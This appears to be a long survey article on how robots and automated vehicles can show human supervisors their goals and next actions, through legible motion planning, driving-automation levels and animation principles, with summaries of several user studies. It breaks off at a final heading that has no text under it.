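# Robot and vehicle interfaces that show human supervisors what the machine intends

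## What a supervisor needs to know about a machine's intent

Many robots and automated vehicles work without a person steering each movement, but they depend on a supervisor who has to notice trouble and step in. To do this, the supervisor needs some knowledge of the machine's intent, which in this field means its goal, its next action and the mode it is in, and does not imply that the machine has a mind. Designers can show intent through the path of a movement, through lamps, sounds and screens, or through the feel of a steering wheel. Researchers in robotics and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) test whether these methods help people predict what the machine will do and stop it when they should.

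Before a robot arm moves, its computer has to work out a trajectory, and it makes practical sense to keep the arm still until the calculation ends. A person nearby takes the motionless arm for an idle one, and then it suddenly moves. *Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) reports that these sudden movements can startle people or catch them standing too close, and that even robotics researchers have narrowly escaped darting arms and moving treads. This can happen even when the robot is working correctly, because planning and idling look the same from outside, and the person needs to know which one the robot is doing.

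### Who is watching, and who can step in

A co-worker stands next to the robot, sees its whole body and usually knows the task. If the robot's arm turns towards a tray of bolts, the co-worker can guess what it will do next. A co-worker who can reach a stop button and whose job includes watching the robot is a supervisor in the full sense.

A bystander, such as a pedestrian in front of an automated car or a visitor in a corridor with a delivery robot, sees the same exterior but often knows nothing about the machine's task. Bystanders have no authority over the machine. They can get out of its way or wait for it to stop, so its next action matters more to them than the reason for it.

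A driver can go by the road, the dashboard and the car's movement, but not the lights or displays meant for people outside. The driver also has the most direct way to intervene, using the wheel and pedals.

Remote operators see only what the cameras and the data link deliver. Thomas Sheridan explains in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that people who operate a distant robot arm easily lose track of its position, orientation and speed. Video makes this worse because it cuts off peripheral vision and conveys depth poorly. Remote operators also differ in what they may do. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* explains that the car industry separates remote assistance, in which a distant person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice, from remote driving, in which that person takes over braking, steering and acceleration. A remote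 assistant who sees that a car is about to turn into a closed street can advise another route but cannot brake the car.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call the supervisor's work supervisory control. The standard early account is *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), which grew out of a workshop of nine experts. The term is based on an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

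The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: planning what the machine should do, instructing its computer, monitoring the execution while making small adjustments, intervening when automatic control is no longer adequate, and learning from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and adjusting form a fast inner loop. An intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer interval, and what the supervisor learns informs the next plan later still.

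Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. The operator needs no display because the door and the passenger are both in plain view, and a closing door will shut unless the operator intervenes.

Most supervisors have less information, because they both see and act through the computer. They may not know whether it is using feedback from the world to correct its actions or running through a sequence without feedback. Where control has several layers, people working at one layer tend not to see the activity at another. Hiding that activity is efficient while all goes well, but it makes the state of the system very hard to work out once something has gone wrong.

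Sheridan and Hennessy write that an ideal system would give its supervisor all the information relevant to the decision at hand and no more, in the most understandable form. It would also alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention and suggest courses of action, or at least show the likely results of each. Limiting the information to what is relevant is probably the hardest part, since a designer has to guess in advance which decision the supervisor will face. To reduce overload, Sheridan and Hennessy suggest offering more than one kind of display, with some showing the task in detail and others summarizing it.

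### The driver's duty at each level of automation

In a car, the supervisor's duties depend on how much of the driving the system does. SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full).

Up to Level 2, the person remains the driver. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. In the words of the chart in SAE Update (2022), "You must constantly supervise these support features". At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver no longer has to monitor the road but must take over on request. *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes this as a change from "You drive, you monitor" to "System drives,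 you must be available to take over upon request". At Level 4, the person is only a passenger, and the car operates within a limited service area. Level 5 removes that limit. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's cars as the current example of Level 4. With no driver on board, any supervision has to be done remotely.

A Level 3 car hands back the driving with an alert called a takeover request, which may give the driver only a few seconds to prepare. In rare cases the car may not issue one. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving* gives the example of a mechanical failure unrelated to the driving system, when the driver has to take over even if the system has issued no request. So even a driver who is allowed to look away from the road needs some sense of how the car is behaving.

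Two details of SAE International's standard matter to display designers. The level applies to the feature in use at that moment, so the driver's duty can change several times in one trip, and a driver who is wrong about which mode the car is in (mode confusion) will follow the wrong duty. The standard also defines each level by the role that the design expects of the person, so a driver who neglects the road still has the driver's role. The levels therefore define who should be watching the road but are not evidence that people manage to do it.

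Level 2 is also spreading to harder roads. Chilton (2026), in *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year*, reports that BMW will bring an updated Level 2 system to city and country roads, starting in Germany in 2027. Despite the headline, Level 2 by definition requires the driver's constant supervision. Audi is introducing a hands-free Level 2 system years after it quit Level 3, according to Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* (2026).

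### Awareness of the situation and of the machine

Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for what a supervisor has to keep in mind. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, the usual one, has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a review in which Endsley found 47 studies, many of them military, where situation awareness predicted performance. That count alone does not show how often researchers looked for the link and failed to find it, but the range of settings suggests that the idea applies widely.

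The three levels help to locate the error in the robot arm case. The person who stood too close correctly perceived that the arm was still, but took this to mean that it was idle. This was an error of comprehension, which a clearer view of the arm would not have prevented, and it led the person to misjudge what the arm would do next, which is the projection level.

Several kinds of information about the machine would have helped. The goal is the end state, such as reaching a particular cup on a crowded table. Motion is legible if an observer can infer that goal from it quickly and confidently. The next action is separate from the goal, because an arm can reach the same cup from the left or the right, and a person with an elbow on the table will want to know which. The mode determines how the machine will respond and who is responsible for what.

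Beyond intent in this narrow sense, a supervisor may need to know the machine's reasons and the limits of its ability. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen et al., 2018) illustrates why reasons are useful. Suppose a planning system has chosen a plan to satisfy three constraints, and a human operator knows from an intelligence report that the third no longer matters. If the system displays the constraints, the operator can tell it to drop the third. Otherwise, the operator may never realise that a better plan exists. The limits of the machine's ability include what it cannot do and how likely it is to fail at its current task. These limits are directly relevant to calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the machine is in the current situation.

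Chen and colleagues arrange this information to match Endsley's levels. Their first level covers the machine's current state, goals and plans. The second covers its reasoning and the constraints on it. The third covers its predictions, along with the chance of success and the uncertainty. They review an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) in which participants watched a simulated landscape for threats while keeping track of a robotic mule, a small ground robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant used four versions of the mule's display: one showed only the first level, one added reasons, one added predictions as well, and one also marked uncertainty.

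Participants understood better why the mule was acting as it did, forecast its future state more accurately and trusted it more when the display included predictions than when it showed only goals and reasons. Marking the uncertainty did not improve these results further, and reported workload did not differ between versions. The effects were modest, as the display accounted for roughly 6 to 10 per cent of the variation in the scores. Participants could not correct the mule, so the experiment is evidence about their awareness but does not show whether they would have stepped in sooner or more wisely.

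Extra information can also slow supervisors down and add to their workload. Helldin and colleagues (2014) found that people working with an automated target classifier made more correct classifications when they could see how accurate and how certain its sensors were, but they took longer to decide and had a higher workload. Mercado and colleagues (2016) found that extra information improved the performance of operators working with a planning system without slowing them down or adding to their workload. The difference matters most when a supervisor has only seconds to act, because an explanation that takes five seconds to read may then be worse than none.

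### From noticing to acting

Intervening takes four steps in sequence: the supervisor has to notice that something needs attention, understand what the machine is doing and where that will lead, decide whether and how to step in, and act. Endsley's perception belongs to the first step, and comprehension and projection to the second. An interface can cause a failure at any of the four.

Suppose a car with partial automation is approaching roadworks where cones close its lane. The cameras lose the lane markings, and the steering assistance switches off while the speed control stays on. If the only sign is a small icon that turns from green to grey, a driver who is rightly watching the road may not notice. A chime would get the driver's attention, but if the car sounds the same chime for low washer fluid, the driver will not understand it. A message that the steering assistance is off would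 explain the chime, but if nothing shows whether the car will still brake for the cones, the driver may put off deciding what to do. Even if the driver notices the warning, understands it and decides to steer around the cones, the speed control may stay on, so that the car holds its speed through a swerve in which the driver expected it to slow down.

The supervisor must complete all four steps before it is too late to act. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Context Dominates* that a takeover takes time: drivers must regain their awareness of the situation, interpret the request and get back to the controls, and long passive monitoring slows them down. A display of the machine's next action can let a supervisor start the four steps before the machine has done anything wrong, whereas a supervisor who can only watch the machine's behaviour cannot start until that behaviour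 changes.

Supervisors can also intervene when they should not. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that if a computer uses an option its operator does not know about, without explaining why, the operator will mistake the action for an error. The operator may then interrupt a machine that was acting correctly, which on a motorway can be as dangerous as failing to interrupt a machine that was making a mistake.

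When a system works too fast, or on too much data, for a person to follow, the National Academies committee does not expect people to step in before an error happens. People may still be able to switch the automation off or change how it behaves afterwards.

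## Planning robot motion so that its goal is clear early

A supervisor watching a robot arm reach for one of two bottles can tell something about its goal from the movement, without a lamp or a screen. If the bottles stand close together and the arm moves straight to one of them, the first part of the reach looks much the same for either. A planner can choose a path that makes the goal clear sooner, which gives the supervisor more time to stop the arm if it is heading for the wrong bottle.

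*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the standard mathematical account and separates legibility from predictability, which roboticists had often treated as the same property. Legible motion reveals a goal that observers do not yet know, while predictable motion matches what they expect once they know the goal. Handwriting shows the same difference. A friend would expect to find someone's diary written in their usual scrawl, but people write more carefully when someone else has to read the note.

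### How an observer infers the goal

The model assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. A cost function, C, assigns every path a number, which is lower for more efficient paths. C could be the path's length, but Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use the sum of squared velocities, which favours smooth movement straight to the goal. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost.

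A path slightly longer than the best one would not surprise people, so the model gives every path some probability, which falls exponentially as the path's cost C rises. The probability is proportional to exp(−C).

Now suppose that the robot started at S and has reached Q. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is heading for a goal G:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before the robot moved. If the observer has no prior knowledge, every goal gets the same value. P(path so far | G) is the share of all paths from S to G that begin with the observed stretch, weighted by how likely each path is.

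Nobody can add up every possible path, so Dragan and Srinivasa use an approximation that needs only the cheapest one. If V_G(X) is the lowest cost of getting from a point X to the goal G, the formula becomes:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

The upper exponential contains the cost of reaching G by way of the path so far, and the lower one contains the cost of going there directly from the start. A goal is therefore probable if the movement so far has been an efficient start toward it. Dividing each goal's value by the total for all goals turns the values into probabilities that add up to one.

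The legibility score is a weighted average over time of the probability of the true goal, G*:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so it is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end. A path therefore scores well if the true goal becomes probable early. The last moments count for little because any path that reaches the goal has made it obvious by then.

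### A worked example

In this example, the cost function is path length. A robot's hand starts at (0, 0), and there are two equally likely goals, at (3, 10) and (−3, 10). The hand is going to the right-hand goal.

The most predictable path is the straight line. A quarter of the way along it, at (0.75, 2.5), the hand is 7.83 units from the right-hand goal and 8.39 from the left-hand one. The distance already covered is the same for both goals, as is the distance from the start, so these terms cancel:

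P(right) = exp(−7.83) / (exp(−7.83) + exp(−8.39)) ≈ 0.64

This is not much better than chance. If the path instead bends through (2.5, 2.5), the hand at that point is 7.52 units from the right-hand goal and 9.30 from the left-hand one, and the probability is about 0.86. The bent path is 11.05 units long, about 6 per cent longer than the straight path, which is 10.44. On the straight path, the probability does not reach 0.86 until the hand is more than halfway to the goal.

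A rough version of the legibility score needs only three moments, with weights of three, two and one:

| Share of path covered | Weight | P(right), straight path | P(right), bent path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| One half | 2 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Weighted average | | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The absolute figures depend on the unit of length, because switching from decimetres to centimetres multiplies every cost by ten. Anyone applying the model has to choose a scale that matches how quickly real observers become sure of the goal.

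The straight path to the right-hand goal is hard to read because it begins as a nearly efficient route to the left-hand one. The closer together the goals are, the harder the straight path is to read and the more the robot's path has to bend. But if the robot is reaching for the middle of three objects in a row, a bend to either side would suggest one of the outer objects, so the straight path is also the most legible.

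### Why exaggeration needs a limit

To find a legible path, the planner starts with the most predictable one and repeatedly shifts it slightly to raise the score. With two possible goals, the path bulges away from the wrong goal. Animators have long used this kind of exaggeration to make actions clear, but here the optimisation produces it without explicit programming. The same mathematics can produce deceptive motion if the planner raises the probability of a goal the robot does not have.

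Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, with two goals and their squared-velocity cost, the score keeps rising as the path bulges further out, however large the bulge already is. This can happen because, as in the worked example, the cost of the path already covered is the same for every goal and cancels, so the formula does not penalize even an enormous detour when it compares the goals. The formula also has to divide all the probability among the goals on its list, but a person who sees an arm swing far out to one side can conclude that it is broken or reaching for something else.

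To fix this, they limit the planner to paths whose cost C is at most β. They call this set of paths a trust region because they trust the formula only while the motion remains fairly efficient.

An online experiment to find a good limit produced 297 usable responses from 320 participants. Each person watched a slow, 28-second video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it when they thought they knew which. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. One group saw the most predictable path, and six other groups each saw a path with a different limit, doubling from 10 to 320.

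Every limit from 20 upwards produced significantly higher scores than the predictable path, and the choice of limit accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores. The average score peaked at a limit of 40. It did not fall significantly after that, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to. But the pattern of responses changed at the highest limits, where most people stopped the video almost at once while others waited until the end.

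This suggested a problem in the middle of the path, so they showed 90 more people only the first half. Viewers of the path with a limit of 40 were better at guessing the goal, and more confident, than viewers of the predictable path or the path with a limit of 320. (The paper gives p = 0.45 for the difference in confidence from the 320 path, but the reported t-value of 2.43 corresponds to about 0.02.) Viewers of the 320 path were also significantly more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. The evidence for a limit therefore comes mainly from this smaller follow-up. The figure of 40 applies to one dot in one layout, and Dragan and Srinivasa list the choice of β for other situations as an unsolved problem.

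### What people expected from HERB

Dragan and Srinivasa also tested whether a path can be more legible yet less predictable than another path to the same goal. They recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reaching for one of two objects standing close together. The person's head was cropped out so that gaze would not reveal the target. Each of the three had two paths, one that the formulas rated as more predictable and one they rated as more legible.

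Some participants stopped the video when they knew the goal, and the researchers again combined speed and accuracy in one score. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference between the two path types was statistically significant, but path type accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. HERB's two paths also had similar theoretical legibility scores, 0.67 and 0.63.

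Other participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. The dot's straight path matched better, as the model predicted. The paper also counts the human reach as a success for the model, although it reports p = 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a typo for 0.028. The prediction was wrong for HERB, because people found its curved reach at least as close to their expectations as the direct one.

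To find out why, the researchers asked five people without a technical background how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One expected it to come in from the right, because its hand was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object. Another also expected an approach from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a human. The third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, in two straight segments. The fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth thought it would push against the other object for support.

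This is a serious difficulty for the model because, if the planner's C is wrong for the person watching, its calculation of what they will infer from a curved path is also unreliable. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could learn C from an observer's demonstrations, or that people could get used to the robot's way of moving. In their early trials, familiarisation helped with the squared-velocity cost but had severe limitations, especially with less natural costs. A co-worker who sees the same arm every day has time to learn how it moves, unlike a passing bystander.

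There is some evidence that legible motion helps people do more than guess a robot's goal. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues found that it made teamwork between people and a robot more fluent on a physical task. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people sharing control of a robot needed 27 per cent less effort when its motion was legible, although the task took 12 per cent longer.

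### When straight motion does as well or better

Other experiments have cast doubt on exaggeration itself. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) first asked 14 volunteers to reach for one of two bottles, either while the experimenter ignored them or while the experimenter watched and they tried to make their target clear through movement alone. When trying to communicate, the volunteers took longer to reach (750 milliseconds on average, up from 650), opened their hands fully earlier in the reach and often changed their grip, but they rarely exaggerated the path.

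The researchers then gave a simulated robot arm these cues, alone and in combination, and had 30 people guess its target from videos. The score was the fraction of the video that had passed when a person guessed correctly, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower was better. The average score without any cues was 0.533. Exaggeration alone worsened it to 0.629. A longer movement combined with a changed grip lowered it to 0.460, and all four cues together gave the best score, 0.444.

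Kebüde and colleagues caution that everyone watched from a single viewpoint, on a flat screen that conveyed depth poorly. They also based the exaggerated path on one volunteer's reach and did not optimise it with a legibility score. Their result shows that a bulge in the path can mislead viewers, but they did not directly test the Dragan and Srinivasa planner.

They also cite an earlier study in which straight motion conveyed a robot's intent better than curved motion. They report that Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, found that simple and straight motions could be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was. But the evidence on straight motion is mixed. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, note that Bodden's group has also found straight lines to be less accurate.

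Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues were concerned that researchers had tested legible motion almost entirely on tidy tables. They had 40 people watch real Baxter robots reach for objects, with either five objects in a row or 20 crowded together. The robot paused along the way so that people could rank their guesses about its target. Guesses were significantly further from the true target on the crowded table, whichever of two legible planners the robot used. A planner that steered the hand around the other objects outperformed an established one in the clutter, but the two did equally well on the tidy table. When asked what would help, participants overwhelmingly wanted smoother motion, and many suggested straight lines.

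Newer planners use machine learning to generate legible motion, and some let a designer adjust how expressive it is. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier learned planner for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is and relying on manual tuning. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a planner that can vary legibility smoothly from low to high. Its tests covered only simulated reaching, without human participants, so they do not show which setting people would find clearest.

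### Planning for the observer's viewpoint

The original model assumes that the observer sees exactly where the robot is. A real observer looks from one place, and a sideways bulge that is obvious from across the table may be almost invisible from the side. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, correct for this by projecting the path and the goals onto the flat image the observer sees. The planner computes the cost and goal probabilities in that image. Seen from the side, a bottle that is further away appears higher up, so the corrected path bulges upwards instead of sideways.

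The method also accounts for places where something hides the robot from view. Changing the path there does nothing for legibility, so the planner routes the robot more or less straight through the hidden area and exaggerates the motion only where people can see it.

In online tests, the corrected paths for a moving dot were significantly more legible than the uncorrected ones, both when an area was hidden (94 responses) and when the dot was seen from the side (196 responses). But near the end of the side-view video the dot moved downwards, and several viewers thought it was changing goals. With a simulated robot arm, the correction raised the share of correct guesses from 20 to 44 per cent. If viewers were choosing between two objects, as in the paper's other examples, 44 per cent is still below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Nikolaidis and colleagues accept that changing the arm's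 path may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest adding head and torso movements.

A path planned for one viewpoint can be less legible from another, which is a problem if several people are watching. The method suits a remote operator better, because the planner can know where the camera is. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni plan routes for robots that move among people, and also consider which way the observer is facing. Their planner places the part of a robot waiter's route that shows its goal where a particular customer can see it.

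### Whether supervisors correct the robot sooner

Most of these experiments asked people to name a goal, but a supervisor also has to decide whether to step in. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this decision with 60 people and a real robot arm. The arm placed coloured shapes in holes of the same colour, and participants could push it towards a different hole whenever they saw fit. Depending on the group, the arm's own plan was right in 25 or 75 per cent of the 64 trials. Its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately illegible. When the motion was illegible, the arm first moved towards holes it was not going to use.

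The researchers expected legible motion to bring earlier corrections and better judgements about when to correct the robot, but they found no evidence of either. The robot's competence mattered more. People failed to correct about 11 per cent of the poor robot's mistakes, but only 3 per cent of the good robot's. They also interfered needlessly in about 10 per cent of the trials that the good robot would have completed correctly, compared with 2 per cent for the poor one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt.

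The timing of the corrections may help explain why legibility made so little difference. With legible motion, participants on average corrected the good robot when 16 per cent of its path remained and the poor one when only 4 per cent remained. With predictable motion, the figures were 14 and 5 per cent. By then, the goal is fairly clear on any path, so people were not using the early warning that legible motion is meant to give. In addition, half of the planned mistakes were misses, in which the arm was going to put the shape down near the right hole, and these are probably hard to spot early on any path. With only ten people for each combination of competence and motion, the study could have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

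### Passing a robot in a hallway

A bystander who meets a robot while walking down a hallway has to move as well as watch. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) argue that this person mainly needs to know on which side the robot will pass and has little use for knowing its destination. They tested this in a University of Michigan laboratory hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Forty-five people walked back and forth, placing stickers at each end, while a wheeled robot drove the other way at 0.33 metres per second.

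Each participant met the robot under five planners. One made the robot's destination legible, which in a straight hallway meant driving efficiently towards the far end. The fixed-side planner showed early which side the robot would pass on, which the researchers had chosen at random. The adaptive-side planner chose the side that the person seemed less likely to take. The Social Momentum planner reinforced whichever way of passing was already emerging from the robot's and the person's movements. The fifth planner avoided collisions but was not designed to show the robot's intent.

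| Planner | Time by which passing was settled before closest approach (seconds) | Robot's share of the avoidance | Rated competence (1–9) | Rated discomfort (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Collision avoidance only | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

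The objective results favoured showing the passing side. People's average acceleration, a measure of how abruptly they changed their movement, was significantly lower with all three passing-side planners than with either of the others. The time in the table shows how early the person and robot settled on a course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart. With the destination planner, they did so only at the last moment. Goyal and colleagues added the measures of timing and avoidance after the main analysis, so these results are exploratory. Unnecessary turning in people's paths did not differ significantly between the planners.

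Participants' ratings depended more on whether the robot adapted. They rated Social Momentum and the adaptive-side planner as more competent than the other three. The fixed-side planner had made their movement smoother, but they rated it no better than plain collision avoidance. The five planners did not differ significantly in ratings of how quickly and accurately participants could tell where the robot was going. This question may have been a poor test of the passing-side planners, since a person in a hallway can easily see where a robot is going without knowing which side it will pass on.

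Social convention complicates the comparison, because the robot and pedestrian passed on the same customary side in 69 per cent of encounters. The fixed-side planner did not account for this custom but still produced better coordination than the destination planner or plain collision avoidance, which suggests that the early signal itself was useful. The two adaptive planners signalled a side and also accommodated the pedestrian, so the experiment cannot separate those effects.

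The second study tested whether these benefits persist when observers are distracted. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention in the goal formula with a number, λ, that divides every cost. A higher λ makes the observer less sure of any goal. In the worked example with two goals, raising λ from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of the right-hand goal from 0.64 to 0.57 at the point on the straight path, and from 0.86 to 0.71 at the bend. An exaggerated path should therefore remain easier to read than a straight one, though both become less clear.

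Another 45 people did the sticker task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. The researchers tested Social Momentum, the adaptive-side planner and plain collision avoidance with this group, and compared the results with data on the same planners from the first study. The distracted group walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second compared with 1.11 in the first study, and reported about twice the mental demand.

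Legible motion still helped on the objective measures. The passing course was settled 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive-side planner and 0.81 seconds with collision avoidance alone. The robot also did slightly more of the avoiding under the two legible planners. Average acceleration was lower with both than with collision avoidance alone, but the difference was statistically significant only for Social Momentum.

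The distracted participants' subjective ratings did not differ significantly between the planners. A direct comparison with the first study's participants, who had preferred legible motion, found no evidence that distraction changed the planners' effects on any measure, so the result does not show that distraction removed that preference. The comparison also did not support the researchers' prediction that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones.

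## Animation principles for showing thought before action

Legibility planners calculate what an observer will infer from a robot's path. Film animators faced a similar problem much earlier, because an audience has to see what a drawn character is about to do and why. ACM SIGGRAPH's *Principles of Traditional Animation Applied to 3D Computer Animation* traces many of their rules to the Walt Disney studios in the 1930s. Disney animators Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston published them in 1981 as the twelve principles of animation. In 1987 John Lasseter of Pixar explained how to use the principles in computer graphics, and roboticists have since applied them to machines.

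Animation principles began as craft knowledge. Schulz, Torresen and Herstad (2019) point out in *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* that the principles had no scientific verification. Disney's artists practised their methods until a few "seemed to produce a predictable result", then taught those to new animators.

Some of the twelve principles, such as solid drawing, mostly concern how a picture looks. Others help a viewer follow a character's intentions. Lasseter held that every movement should look like the result of a thought process. A robot's counterpart to thought is computation, such as working out a path for its arm, and nobody can see it unless a designer gives it some outward sign.

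### What the robot does and what the viewer infers

Anticipation is a preparation for the main action, as when a person draws an arm back before throwing. A robot can turn its head towards a door handle before its arm moves, so the viewer can tell that the arm will soon move and where. The length of the preparation is also informative. Takayama and colleagues quote Lasseter's example of a character who wants to snatch cheese from a mousetrap. The eyes move well before the hand because this is a big decision. If something surprises the character, the body moves first.

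Staging means presenting an action so that nobody can mistake it. One test is whether the action is clear from the silhouette alone. A robot handing over a cup could hold it out to one side instead of in front of its chest, so that its outline shows both arm and cup. The viewer can then tell what the robot is holding and who it is for. Schulz and colleagues suggest that staging could help people who check on a robot from a distance.

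Timing covers speed and pauses. A pause before a reach looks like hesitation, while a quick, direct reach looks confident. Animators also make most movements start and end slowly, which roboticists call easing. Starting gradually gives the viewer time to notice that the robot is moving, and slowing gradually shows that it is about to stop.

Exaggeration makes the important part of a movement larger. Legibility planners produce it through optimisation, but Gielniak and Thomaz (2012), in *Enhancing Interaction Through Exaggerated Motion Synthesis*, added it deliberately to the gestures of a humanoid robot called Simon. Their program increases the turning force in the joints that contribute most to the movement and reduces it in the others, within the limits of the motors. They tracked the eyes of 68 people, who looked longer at the exaggerated parts of the body and less at the rest. Exaggeration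 could therefore draw a supervisor's eyes to the arm that is about to act, but also away from a second arm that matters just as much.

Follow-through shows how an action ends and leads into the next one. After putting down a box, a robot might draw back its arm and turn towards the next shelf to show that the first job is over. A reaction adds a response to the outcome. In Takayama and colleagues' animations, the robot raised its torso slightly and rolled away briskly after a success, and sank and moved off slowly after a failure. A viewer can infer from this that the robot has detected the result, which is useful because a robot that has not detected a dropped cup may carry on as if it were still holding it.

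### More confidence without more accuracy

Takayama and colleagues tested reaction and forethought, their term for anticipation that makes a robot look as if it is thinking. Dooley, a Pixar animator, made clips of the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, opening a door, delivering a drink, ushering a person into a room or asking someone to help plug it in. In the plain clips, the robot made only the movements the task required, much as the real PR2 did at the time. In the clips with forethought, it also looked in the direction it was about to turn and shifted slightly towards the person or object. At the door, it looked around the handle and scratched its head.

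The 273 viewers came from local mailing lists and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each watched four clips that ended before the main action, then four that showed the outcome, two of them successes and two failures. For each viewer, the robot showed forethought in either all or none of the first four clips, and a reaction in either all or none of the last four. After each clip, viewers wrote what they thought the robot was trying to do and rated how sure they were from 1 to 7. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained either of two verbs, such as "open" or "enter" for the door.

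Forethought significantly raised how sure viewers were, from an average of 5.20 to 5.69, but did not significantly affect their accuracy (p = 0.37). Accuracy depended far more on the task. Viewers were correct 84 per cent of the time for the door, 78 per cent for the plug, 64 per cent for the drink and 29 per cent for the ushering.

Takayama and colleagues suggest that forethought may have added little because the clips were staged so clearly. The door clip showed only a robot, a person and a door, so viewers could infer the task from the scene. The scoring was also crude. It accepted only the verbs "direct" and "greet" for the ushering clip, so a viewer who wrote that the robot was inviting someone in would have been marked wrong. The experiment therefore does not rule out that forethought helps people read a robot correctly in a more cluttered or ambiguous setting.

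Still, confidence without accuracy may not help a supervisor. Averaged over the four tasks, about 36 per cent of answers did not match the accepted verbs, yet viewers' average confidence was above 5 out of 7 whether or not the robot showed forethought. Supervisors who are unsure what a robot will do may keep watching it with a hand near the stop button. Those who feel sure may look away, and if they have misread the robot, they will discover the mistake later. Extra confidence does help a supervisor who has read the robot correctly but might otherwise stop it needlessly.

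The paper does not report viewers' confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so it does not show whether forethought also made mistaken viewers more confident. Viewers also wrote what they would do next if they were the person beside the robot, which is closer to a supervisor's decision, but the paper does not analyse those answers.

Showing forethought made the robot about half a point more appealing and more approachable, but had no significant effect on how safe it seemed. It also only partly solves the problem of people mistaking a planning robot for an idle one. The expressive movement came an instant before the action, so it showed that the robot was about to move, but a robot could still stand motionless during a long calculation before that.

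A more recent experiment, *See What I Mean?* (Ebisu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), compared people's sense of understanding with their actual understanding. The researchers asked 37 passers-by in a university atrium to guide a small Cozmo robot through a maze. The robot had information about walls that the participants could not see, while they could see fire hazards that the robot could not detect. Its screen showed eyes or icons as cues, animated for some participants and still for others.

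People who saw the animated cues trusted the robot more, with an average rating of 7.9 compared with 6.1 for the still ones. But animation made little difference to how well they later explained what the cues meant. On a scale from 0 to 2, their explanations scored 1.32 for animated icons and 1.40 for still icons, and 0.89 for animated eyes and 0.84 for still eyes. Their ratings of how well they understood the robot did not correlate significantly with these scores, although the experiment was small enough to miss a moderate correlation.

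### Giving the cue earlier

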